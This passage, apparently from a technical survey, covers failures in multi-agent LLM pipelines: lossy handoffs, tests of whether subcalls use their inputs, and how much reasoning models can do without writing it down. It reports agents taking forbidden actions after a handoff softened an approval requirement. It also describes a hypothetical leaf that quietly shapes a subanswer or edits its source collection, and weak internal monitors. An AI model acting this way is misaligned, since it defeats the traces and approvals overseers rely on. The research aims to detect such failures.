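These numbers come from mathematics, where losing a single relationship usually makes the answer wrong. On a simple task with letters, two models lost less in all four comparisons. The pipelines were also handwritten, and each call saw only the last message, while many real systems pass along more of the history. The largest model tested had 24 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model is likely to have. Newer models also lost points. Gemma-4-12B can solve 86.5% of MATH-500 in one call, but it lost 37.0 points in the main pipeline. On average, the re-grounded pipelines still scored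 seven points below a single call, so splitting up problems this short is a poor way to raise accuracy.

### Conditions that lose their force

A sender can also mention a condition without making clear that it must be met. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies handoffs in simulated office work. In one example, the task is to send a summary to a supplier before a deadline, but sharing it outside the company requires a security review that hasn't taken place. A reviewing call detects this. The call that writes the handoff then describes the approval as a formality that shouldn't delay the summary. The call that carries out the task states that approval is missing, but still outputs a request to send the summary.

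A reader skimming this trace would see the missing approval in every message. Across 1,296 runs, the reviewer always spotted the problem, and handoffs that copied its finding always preserved it. When the handoff left the problem for someone else to resolve later, the condition stopped being binding in 76.7% of cases, and the last call chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. Sun and colleagues designed these situations to put pressure on the handoff, so the rates don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. Even a light summary weakened the condition in a quarter of cases, but led to no forbidden actions.

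To separate the sender's part from the receiver's, the researchers took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and changed one thing at a time. Unchanged, the handoffs led to forbidden actions in 85.2% of runs. But the receiver, which was the last call, was already able to obey the condition if it was stated as one. When the researchers added four items of information (a stop label, the unmet condition, who can resolve it, and what to do in the meantime), the receiver recognised the obstacle in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%, and never took a forbidden action.

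In another version, Sun and colleagues left the handoffs as they were and told the last call to check for authorisation. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the handoffs were still damaged. Anyone who judged that system by its final actions would have thought the handoffs were fine.

### Counting failures in real runs

Cases like these come from experiments designed to produce them. Other researchers have read the records of failed runs and classified what went wrong. The best-known attempt, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), identified 14 kinds of failure from more than 1,600 traces of seven popular systems. Disobeying the task specification made up 11.8% of the recorded failures, failing to ask for clarification 6.8%, and withholding information only 0.85%.

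That last figure seems to contradict *AgentAsk* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which audited 824 execution logs. It classed 29.1% of the errors at handoffs as data gaps, where the sender leaves out something such as a unit or a condition. Another 27.3% were ambiguous references, 36.8% were mistaken content that later calls took as true, and 6.8% were tasks the receiver wasn't suited to.

The two groups counted different things. Lin and colleagues looked only at messages between agents, while Cemri and colleagues classified everything that went wrong in a run, including repeated steps and poor checking at the end. The same event can also fit more than one label. In one run that Cemri and colleagues describe, an agent knew what form a username had to take but didn't tell its supervisor, and the supervisor didn't ask. This could be labelled as the sender withholding information or the receiver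 failing to ask for it. Cemri and colleagues also warn that failures that look alike can have different causes, so I wouldn't use either set of percentages to decide whether senders or receivers are more to blame.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a builder can't tell from a system's design which of the 14 failures to expect.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares failed and successful debates, in which several models answer the same question and revise their answers after seeing one another's. Mistakes in reasoning were equally common in both, at about 35%. But a wrong framing of the problem persisted through the discussion in 60% of the failed debates and only 8% of the successful ones. Debating models have several rounds in which to notice that they have misunderstood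 the question, whereas a leaf usually gets one message and returns one answer.

### Better specifications

The simplest remedy is to write more detailed instructions. When Anthropic built its research system, the lead agent at first gave subagents instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. All three readings fit the instruction, so what Anthropic describes as misinterpretation looks more like an omission by the lead agent. Anthropic's engineers concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) adds criteria for success and a point at which to stop and report uncertainty. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, requires every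 subagent's prompt to be self-contained.

This advice is sensible, but a sender who can see the whole conversation can easily overlook what the receiver lacks. The orchestrators in *AppSci-Bench* were told to include relevant context, and many still left out the field name. A fuller specification can also reveal too much, including the answer the sender expects.

Required fields make some omissions harder. In *LCM* (2026), a system for managing long contexts, a subagent that delegates work must state both what it is handing over and what it is keeping. The main aim is to prevent endless delegation, but the rule also makes the subagent separate the delegated work from its own. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the coding sub-agent the interface description as a file, so that no model has to paraphrase it. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the last call recognised the obstacle in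 only 40.6% of runs when the label with the instruction to stop was left out, but in more than 90% when any one of the other three items was left out.

A field ensures that the sender provides a value, but the value can still be wrong. If the mountain leaves had to return the name of an American state, they could not have returned "Marin County", but they could still have returned "California" for a passage describing the peak in Jamaica.

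### Restating and asking

A leaf can restate its task before it starts, much as pilots repeat a controller's instructions so the controller can catch mistakes. This can expose a misreading, but only if the restatement goes back to a call or a person who knows what the sender meant. It does little about omissions, because a leaf that receives "Where is Mount Diablo?" can restate the question perfectly. Restating can also introduce losses. One of Bu and colleagues' pipelines starts with a call that rephrases the problem. The average loss was small, but with Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 it reached 34.0 points.

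Asking questions can recover information that the sender left out. Lin and colleagues placed a small model at every handoff to read the message and decide whether to ask a question, whom to ask, and what to say. They trained it first on examples from a stronger model, then with reinforcement learning that penalized asking too often. Across four existing systems and five benchmarks, the small model raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 3.5 points, while using GPT-5 to ask the questions raised it by 4.4 to 4.7 points. On a set of school mathematics problems, the small model added 8% to the running time and GPT-5 added 29%.

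A single question resolved 82.5% of data gaps but only 58.3% of ambiguous references. It is also hard to ask for a missing detail when the request looks complete, as "Where is Mount Diablo?" does. In *AppSci-Bench*, the simulated customer gave details only on request, and Claude Opus 5 obtained 65% of the requirements. Human specialists typically went back to the customer more than 20 times, and obtained at least 88% in 10 of 13 recorded attempts. Some systems also give subagents no chance to ask questions. In Anthropic's 2025 research system, the lead agent waited for its subagents to finish and couldn't steer them while they worked.

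### Re-grounding against isolation

Re-grounding has the strongest experimental support of these remedies and needs no extra calls. Unlike asking a question, it also works when the missing information goes unnoticed. If the prompt for the final call in the mountain example had included the original question along with "Marin County" and "Contra Costa County", the model would very likely have placed both counties in California.

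Re-grounding can prevent misunderstandings, but it removes the isolation that protected leaves from biasing remarks. If the user added "I'm fairly sure they're in different states", a lookup leaf given the original question also gets that remark, which could bias its answer. The question also includes the other mountain, so the leaf may answer for both.

Re-grounding a call in the original problem also makes the trace less informative. If a call receives only a message, its answer has to come from that message or from training. A re-grounded call can ignore the message and solve the whole problem again. Gemma-3-12B could solve most of MATH-500 in a single call, so the accuracy figures don't show whether its re-grounded calls used the earlier work or bypassed it. A call that sees the original may still not rely on it. Gong and colleagues found receivers that adopted another model's wrong answer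 despite having good evidence.

On long tasks, the fuller context also brings more errors. Anchan and Sen define a "handoff tax", *h*, using *G*, the negative logarithm of an agent's chance of completing a piece of work when it starts from either a summary (*G*<sub>M</sub>) or the full history (*G*<sub>H</sub>). If context length makes no difference, *h* = *G*<sub>M</sub> − *G*<sub>H</sub>. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time with the full history and 80% with the summary has an *h* of ln(0.9/0.8), or about 0.12. If longer contexts cause errors, the summary's shorter length gives it an advantage that partly hides the effect of what it left out, so Anchan and Sen add that advantage back. A builder choosing between the summary and the full history needs to know both amounts.

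Current products leave much of this choice to the user or the model. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a type of subagent called a fork inherits the whole conversation instead of starting fresh. The handbook recommends a fresh subagent for independent judgement and a fork for continuing the current line of reasoning. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a delegation tool with a similar switch that is off unless the sender turns it on.

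There are also options in between. The system in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) keeps the main conversation from its subagents but gives them selected background notes, such as a list of statements already known to be false, with counterexamples. Bu and colleagues' results suggest another compromise: re-ground only the call after the handoff that loses the most, and leave the others isolated. In the mountain example, only the final call could see the original question. The user's guess could still influence the final answer, but not the two lookups, which a reader could check against the passages.

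## Does the leaf use the input it was given?

The lookup for Mount Diablo can return "California" without using its passage, and the trace won't show it.

A leaf ignores an input if its answer stays the same when the input changes in a way that should change the answer. Testing for this means editing the input, calling the leaf again and comparing the answers, because a single run gives the answer to only one version of the input.

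A leaf that ignores its input can still answer correctly, either from memory or from a clue in the question, such as "the Californian peak Mount Diablo", and the correct answer hides the fault. This does no harm until the input contains something the model doesn't already know. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of the men's football World Cup. A model trained before the summer of 2026 will remember Argentina as champions, but Spain beat Argentina in that year's final. Builders often supply a document because they expect the model's memory to be out of date, so a leaf that ignores documents will fail when the document is most needed.

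### Right answers with half the question missing

Language researchers ran into this problem in 2018, with much smaller models. In a task called natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false, or leaves it open. For a large dataset called SNLI, crowd workers took photo captions as premises and wrote a hypothesis of each kind for every caption. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018). It got 67.0% right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common answer. The classifier could do this because the workers' wording often hinted at the answer. They often made a hypothesis false by adding a word like "nobody", and since many captions described dogs, the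 word "cat" was also a good sign of a false hypothesis.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues tried the same thing on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). On six of them, their model was clearly more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. On one of those six, it scored 86.6% without the premises, compared with 80.6% for the best published result at the time.

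Some reading-comprehension tests had similar weaknesses. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained models on data in which either the questions or the passages were random. In one test, a model reads 20 sentences from a children's book and fills in a missing word in the next sentence. When the missing word was a verb, one model did slightly better without the story (55.7%) than with it (52.5%). In two other tests, models did much worse without the real passage. On SQuAD, where the answer is a stretch of text from the passage, one model's score for overlap with the right answer fell from 79.1 to 4.0. On a test made from CNN news stories, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 25.6%. That test replaces all names with arbitrary markers, which probably made it harder to answer without the passage, because a model can't recall anything about a person it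 can't identify.

All of these models were trained without part of the input, so they show only that a model *could* get the answers without it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether ordinary models do the same. They took examples that a simpler model had answered correctly from clues like these, and rewrote the context by hand so that the right answer changed. This gave 600 edited examples, which they tested on RoBERTa, a model trained on complete examples from the same flawed datasets. RoBERTa got at least three quarters right in every category except edits that turned an open hypothesis into a true one, where it got 42%. It had mostly learned to use the context, even though it could often have answered without it.

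### Four ways to change an input

A tester can change a leaf's input in four main ways. The table shows each one applied to the passage about Mount Diablo, for a leaf instructed to answer from the passage or reply "not stated".

| Test | The passage becomes | A leaf that uses the passage answers | What a pass or failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Nothing | Not stated | The leaf may use a passage when it has one and fall back on memory when it doesn't |
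| Replacement | A passage about a river in Romania | Not stated | The leaf may check only whether the passage is about Mount Diablo |
| Swap | A passage that places Mount Diablo in Nevada | Nevada | The leaf may read the passage and reject it as false |
| Paraphrase | The same facts in different words | California | A leaf that ignores the passage gives the same answer |

The easiest test is to remove the input. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models 200 questions about images without attaching any images. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. Four frontier models also kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on six standard benchmarks without the images. So if an X-ray fails to upload in a decomposed system, the next call may still receive a fluent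 diagnosis of it. However, the experiment doesn't show that models ignore the images they do receive, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that it does.

In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replace part of the input with the matching part of another randomly chosen example. They don't simply remove it, because a model may behave oddly when part of its usual input is missing. An attentive model should then switch to a neutral answer such as "no answer", so they count how often it does, excluding cases where it already gave the neutral answer. They checked 50 of these mismatched pairs by hand for each of ten datasets and found that the right answer had changed in 92–100% of them. They also found that adding worked examples to GPT-3's prompt made it more accurate but less attentive. A developer who tuned that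 prompt only for accuracy would have made the leaf worse at using its input without noticing.

A leaf can pass the replacement test while using nothing from the passage except its topic. It might return "not stated" when the passage is about a Romanian river, but answer from memory whenever the passage mentions Mount Diablo. Of the four tests, only the input swap test detects this, because it changes the answer in the passage and keeps the topic the same.

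Paraphrasing serves as a control, since a leaf's answer can change just because its prompt looks different. Fouilhé and colleagues gave models a false statement, for example that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. In Pythia-2.8B, an older model, inserting about 128 tokens of text about plant cells between the statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93%. In some other models, unrelated text lowered that share by as much as 38.8 points. Before attributing a changed answer to the new facts in a swapped passage, the tester should also make an edit of similar size that leaves the facts alone.

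### Moving Mount Diablo to Nevada

To run the swap on the two-mountains question, a tester edits the passage for the second lookup so that it places Mount Diablo in Washoe County, Nevada, instead of Contra Costa County, California. The county has to change along with the state because a leaf could reasonably infer from "Contra Costa County" that the peak was in California. Everything else stays the same, so the first lookup should still return "California".

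| Second lookup | Comparison | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | No | Both calls used their inputs |
| California | Yes | The lookup ignored its passage, and the comparison remains untested |
| Nevada | Yes | The comparison ignored the lookup's answer |
| "The passage seems to be wrong" | Depends on the final call | The lookup read the passage and didn't believe it |

*That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of code generation, similarly sorts answers into those that match the model's memory, those that match the supplied text, and all others. The third group is worth keeping separate because a leaf that answers "Oregon" has made some mistake other than answering from memory. Answers can also vary between runs with the same prompt, so the tester should repeat both the unedited and the edited run.

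When the lookup returns "California", the comparison receives the same two answers as before, so the run provides no new information about the comparison. To test the comparison, the tester has to give it "California" and "Nevada" directly.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on 12 models. In one of their four tasks, a model marks a chemistry answer against a list of points and then gives a score, which follows from the list by simple arithmetic. The researchers edited the list so that the score should change, then asked the model for the score again. They measured how often the model's answer agreed with its own list before the edit, and how often its answers agreed with the list both before and after. On three of the four tasks, the second rate was about 18 to 23 percentage points lower on average.

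The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the biggest gap. When asked to trace a short program and state its output, the model gave an answer that matched its own trace 74% of the time, but matched both before and after an edit only 16% of the time. The program was still in the prompt, so the model may well have worked out the output again from the program, as a re-grounded call can. The gap largely disappeared when the model passed its list to an external tool to calculate the answer. The researchers switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode, and none of the 12 models is a current frontier model, so the size of the gap may be different today.

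### Correcting for chance

A leaf that ignores its input will still be right some of the time. Let *a* be the leaf's accuracy after the swap, and *c* the accuracy that a leaf ignoring the input would get on the same tests. Suppose the leaf uses its input in a share *u* of cases, always correctly, and ignores it in the rest. Its accuracy is then

*a* = *u* + (1 − *u*)*c*,

which gives

*u* = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

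If the leaf does no better than one that ignores its input, *u* is 0, and if it is always right, *u* is 1.

Suppose the leaf answers Yes or No to "Is this peak in California?" for 200 peaks. For each peak, the tester tosses a coin and writes a passage that places it in California on heads and in Nevada on tails. The coin toss doesn't depend on the peak's real location, so a leaf that ignores the passages will get half of the answers right on average, however much it remembers, and *c* is 0.5. If the leaf gets 170 right, *a* is 0.85 and *u* is (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.70.

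Chance also affects *a*. Its standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/200), or about 0.025, so an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.80 to 0.90. The corresponding interval for *u* is 0.60 to 0.80, which is twice as wide because the formula divides by 1 − *c*. If the leaf had to name the state instead, a random guess among fifty would be right 2% of the time, and the same 170 correct answers would give a *u* of about 0.85, with an interval of about 0.80 to 0.90. Open questions are therefore better than Yes-or-No questions for this test.

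Without the coin, *c* can be hard to estimate. A tester might run the leaf without its input, but the result depends on how the tester asks. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 usually scored lower when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they asked the question as if the image were there. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) also removes the question, leaving only the answer options, which shows how much the options alone reveal about the answer.

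Training on a test's questions can also teach a model patterns that it wouldn't pick up otherwise. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends training a model on the text of the test, without the images, and scoring it on questions held back from training. On one benchmark, this raised a small model's score by 17.9 points. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with three billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every frontier model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since a model can do this without images, a high score on that benchmark is no evidence that a model used the X-ray.

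This problem remains when a language model writes the test passages. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that answers could also be predicted from model-written hypotheses alone.

If the estimate of *c* is too low, *u* comes out too high. If the true *c* were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the leaf in the example would have a *u* of about 0.63. *u* can also come out too low, because the calculation assumes that a leaf which uses its input is always right. A leaf that reads every passage but sometimes misreads one will get a *u* below 1, so it helps to check whether its wrong answers match what the model would answer from memory.

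### Memory against the document

Fouilhé and colleagues ran their test of false capitals on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters, using 47,299 prompts that covered 218 countries. On average, the models gave the remembered capital 30% of the time. The figure was 58% for countries' official languages and only 7% for the headquarters of companies. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, but the wording of the question could matter more than anything about the model. Changing the end of the prompt from a plain question to "Of course, the capital of Poland is" altered one model's reliance on memory by 95 percentage points. A builder who measures a leaf with one template therefore learns very little about how it will behave when deployed with another.

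A single false sentence is weak evidence, and current models do much better with whole documents. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and made ten fictional versions of each, replacing the real people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. They kept the structure of the text and questions the same, so both versions required the same reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 95.7% of the questions right on the real documents and 92.3% on the fictional ones.

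The drop in accuracy is small, but the share of wrong answers rose from 4.3% to 7.7%. All nine models in the study did worse on fictional documents, especially on questions that required some inference. They almost never gave the answer that was true of the real document. On reasoning questions whose right answer had changed, at most 3.2% of the wrong answers matched the real document. The models were therefore reading the documents, and their memory seems to have made familiar material easier to reason about, though Tighidet and colleagues didn't identify how.

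### Ignored tool results

Many leaves get their input from a tool, such as a search engine or a database. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) gave 19 models 750 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate that required a tool. The tools were fake and returned values that differed from what a model would probably remember, so an answer that used the remembered value would be easy to spot. Two Llama 3.1 models did badly, and the smaller one ignored the returned data in 30.4% of tasks. The other 17 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, ignored it in 0.7% to 5.5% of tasks. These models much more often failed to call the tool at all, in 12–29% of tasks. A missing call is easier to find than an ignored result, because a trace shows whether a model called a tool.

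Ignored results appear more common in some harder settings. In *When to Trust Tools?* (2026), models solved difficult mathematics problems with a tool's help. For every model and dataset, at least 15% of the errors were cases where the tool was right but the model stuck to its own reasoning. This is a share of errors, so a model that rarely made mistakes would rarely do this. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) studied agents that retrieve notes from earlier sessions. In 55 episodes from its hardest tasks, the retrieved notes contained the correct, latest value, but the agents acted on it in only 30. Better retrieval barely helped, since the agents already had the right value.

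### Inputs that deserve to be ignored

A swapped passage about a real place is usually false, so a leaf that doesn't output the passage's claim that Mount Diablo is in Nevada may still have processed the passage. A leaf that repeats whatever its input says gets a perfect score on the swap test, even though repeating false input is also a fault.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured this opposite fault in 14 models. They altered web search results, subagent reports and program output, and counted how often the false content reached the final answer. Plausible false search results did so 68.0% of the time. Even when the model had shown that it could answer the question correctly without searching, it gave the false answer 56.4% of the time. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer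 to Albert II after a doctored search. When a subagent read a long document and reported on it, false claims in its report reached the final answer 94.7% of the time. Some models questioned a result in their reasoning, and even stated the correct value, but still gave the user the false one.

The studies by Soni and by Yang and colleagues both replace a tool's output with something false, but Soni counts following it as success and Yang and colleagues count it as failure. Which is right depends on the leaf's job, so the specification should settle it. A lookup leaf could be instructed to report where the passage places the peak, even if the passage is wrong, and a separate call could judge whether the passage is reliable. Or the leaf could report both the passage's answer and its own doubts. When Yang and colleagues instructed models to verify what their tools returned, the models followed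 fewer false results and were nearly as accurate as before when the results were correct.

Invented names avoid conflicts between the passage and the leaf's memory. If the passage places a fictional Mount Orrin in Nevada, the leaf has no remembered location to conflict with it, and "Nevada" is the correct answer. But this test can't show whether the leaf would follow a passage that contradicts what it has learned about a real mountain, such as Mount Diablo. A tester who cares about outdated knowledge needs both kinds of passage.

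Fouilhé and colleagues found a related problem in small models. When the prompt contained a conflicting statement about who wrote a book, some models almost never answered from memory. Many of these models couldn't name the author even without that statement, so the result didn't show that they were using the prompt over a memorized answer. Before running a swap, the tester should ask the question without any passage and note which answers the leaf can already give.

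### Inputs that repeat what the model knows

In the ordinary run of the mountain example, the passage and the model's memory both lead to "California". Either would have been enough by itself, and no swap can determine which one produced the answer. A swap can only show what the leaf does when the two disagree. This is usually what a builder needs to know, because the source makes no difference to the user when the two agree.

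Whether a leaf uses the passage it was given matters to someone who reads the trace as an explanation. Removing the passage doesn't settle the question, because a leaf that can produce the right answer without the passage will give the same answer whether it normally uses the passage or ignores it.

### Swaps that the leaf notices

Replacing a leaf's input with an implausible one can make the leaf seem to use its input less than it does. Yang and colleagues varied how believable their false search results were. Models adopted plausible false answers, such as former chancellor Olaf Scholz in a search for the German chancellor, 68.0% of the time. They adopted invented names and implausible numbers 36.9% of the time, and answers to unrelated questions, such as "11", only 12.6% of the time. A tester who used only the unrelated answers would conclude that the models hardly used their search results.

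Such differences may explain why earlier studies disagreed. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares one study in which models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time with another in which they followed the supplied text 96% of the time. In the first, researchers only replaced a name in an existing passage, while in the second, they gave the models fluent text that supported the new answer. Fouilhé and colleagues also found that a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 of their models more likely to follow the false statement.

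When Tighidet and colleagues replaced names and numbers in a document, the model's accuracy fell as the share replaced approached half, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. A document about the Apollo programme with a few invented astronauts conflicts with what the model learned in training, whereas one about a wholly fictional programme doesn't. People spent about two hours preparing each of the 100 documents, and corrected almost half of the questions and answers that an AI agent had drafted.

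### Inputs outside the test

A leaf may use its input in every test and still ignore it elsewhere. In Soni's study, the typical rate of ignored results was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity, using the stricter of two scoring methods and excluding the Llama models. A leaf tested only on cybersecurity would therefore have seemed to use its input almost every time. Soni suggests that models have stronger expectations about share prices and company values, though the fake values may also have been easier to dismiss in some fields than in others.

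A swap test is therefore better when its passages come from the leaf's real work instead of being invented, and when their length and the wording of the question vary. Even then, a few hundred swaps can easily miss a rare failure. The results also go out of date when the model changes, since further training can make it stop following its passages even as the system's answers improve.

Some tests can run while the system is in use. Asadi and colleagues describe a related system for interpreting heart scans, in which the coordinating program compares each model's answer with its answer when the image is missing or the question is rephrased. The individual models sometimes described images they hadn't received, but the whole system never did, and its diagnoses stayed as accurate as before. This requires extra calls for every question. In a text lookup, getting the same answer without the passage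 would also be weak evidence of a problem, because the leaf may have learned Mount Diablo's location during training.

### What a look inside the network adds

All of these tests work from outside the network and need at least one extra call. Researchers who have access to a network's internal numbers can try to see the choice between memory and passage as it happens. Fouilhé and colleagues tracked the probabilities of the remembered capital and the false one using the logit lens, which converts the network's state after each layer into probabilities for the next word. In every model family tested, a clear preference appeared only in the second half of the network.

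This shows where the preference becomes readable, but not what caused it. Other researchers have looked for attention heads (the components that move information between words) that consistently favour either memory or the prompt. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, a 2025 study found that these heads can switch roles when the conflict between memory and prompt changes slightly. A monitor that watched one head would therefore be unreliable.

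*Mirage Probes* (2026) trains small classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal state whether it is relying on an image or only appears to be. A good probe could flag a suspicious leaf answer in a live run without a second call. But the study labels its training examples by comparing the model's answers with and without the image. If the model could have answered without the image but used it anyway, the comparison can give the wrong label, and the probe may learn the mistake. Anyone who builds a similar monitor for a lookup leaf would need swapped passages to check how often it is right.

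## Does the leaf do more than its subtask?

A leaf can interpret its specification correctly, use its input, and still do more than its subtask. Suppose a lookup leaf has to name the state where its passage places Mount Diablo, and the passage is about the Mount Diablo in Jamaica. The leaf's input also shows that the user is comparing Mount Diablo with Mount Tamalpais. The leaf computes that the two Californian peaks share a state, and returns "California" so that the comparison gives Yes. The trace shows a lookup followed by a comparison, but the leaf had already answered the whole question and chosen a subanswer to fit that answer.

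A leaf can also overreach by returning extra information. A leaf asked only where Mount Diablo is might return "California, like Mount Tamalpais", and the comparison call could copy that instead of making the comparison itself. A leaf with tools can also take actions outside its subtask. If it can edit the collection that the passages come from, it might replace the Jamaican passage with a Californian one, which would change the material for every later question.

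Much of a leaf's extra work is harmless. A leaf that adds the peak's height only wastes a few words. A leaf that works out the whole question but returns the same state it would have returned anyway doesn't make the trace wrong about that state. The trace becomes misleading when the extra work changes a subanswer, or when a later call relies on information the plan never requested. Someone checking the steps is then checking an argument the system didn't use. Actions need to be judged separately, because they can do damage even when the trace records them perfectly.

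### Reasoning that leaves no text

To make its subanswer fit a conclusion about the whole question, a leaf has to reach that conclusion without writing it down. It can do this because a network does a lot of computation for each word it produces. The text passes through dozens of layers, each working on the previous layer's output, and only the last layer's output becomes a word.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a measure of how much room this gives a model. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations, each waiting for the one before, that fits between two readable points such as two written words. The operations are simple ones like adding or multiplying two numbers, and those that can run side by side don't lengthen the chain. For a toy network with two hidden layers of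 four units each, the chain has at most nine operations. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, the upper bound is

11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*,

where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. At the longest text the model accepts, this comes to 11,662. Doubling the text adds only 20 operations, so nearly all of the depth comes from the network itself. For the Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters, the bound is 4,490.

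These figures count arithmetic, which doesn't convert directly into steps of an argument. They also don't limit work done in parallel. The trace of the mountain question shows three calls, but the locations of Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo don't depend on each other, so a network could do the same reasoning in two steps by recalling both locations at once and then comparing them.

### How many steps fit into one call

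Researchers first looked for such reasoning in prompts that require recalling one fact and then using it to recall another. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used prompts like "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". A model has to identify Stevie Wonder without writing his name, then recall his mother. For some types of relation, the researchers found strong evidence that models did this in more than 80% of prompts. Across all types, the evidence was good for the first step but only moderate for the second, and larger models did better only on the first.

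A model may have seen two real facts combined during training, so it wouldn't need to reason to combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) ruled this out by training models on invented facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

By January 2026 the best models were much better at multi-step reasoning without writing out the steps. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, and accepted only an immediate answer.

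| Model | Two steps, correct (%) | Three steps, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

Every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and estimated a bit under a 10% chance that the workaround seriously inflated the result. Models did better when a question needed several facts that didn't depend on one another. On sums of two facts, such as an atomic number plus an age at death, Gemini 3 Pro got 89% right and Claude Opus 4.5 nearly 86%. The mountain question has the same structure and is probably easier.

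The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro in the table come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without this filler, Gemini 3 Pro dropped to 46% and 18%. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found the same effect in open-weight models. DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of small systems of equations when it had to answer immediately, and 61% when a row of dots followed the question. When the researchers copied the network's internal numbers at the dots from one problem into another, the answer changed in about 35% of cases, so the model was using those positions to compute. Filler placed before the question didn't help. A template that puts boilerplate after a leaf's question may therefore let the leaf compute more than one that ends with the question, although Brauer and colleagues tested only meaningless filler.

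GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, went well beyond these results. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, told the model to give its answer in the first token, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens on any run. Each question in one group described a city whose airport is named after an inventor, and asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The questions differed in how they identified the city.

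| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra, correct (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100 | 30 |
| The national capital furthest down the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The national capital furthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" in place of Ulm | 20 | 0 |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when at least one needs a fairly obscure fact, and the limit of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, at two or three. The test was informal and used only 24 prompts, but the gap between the models is too large to be chance.

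Other measurements express difficulty as the time a person would need. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Astra could solve mathematics problems without written reasoning that take a human expert about half an hour. According to the news site Transformer, that was about ten times better than GPT-5.6 Sol. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) estimated that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time is between eight minutes and an hour. Astra got at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets of problems, so the tests contained too few hard problems to find its limit. The researchers added ten imaginary sets of very long problems and assumed that Astra would fail them all. One commenter objected that nothing in the data justified this assumption and that the data showed only that the figure is "somewhere north of 8 minutes". Astra's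 ability was also very uneven. It followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake, but solved only 24% of the crossword problems and 15% of the KenKen number puzzles.

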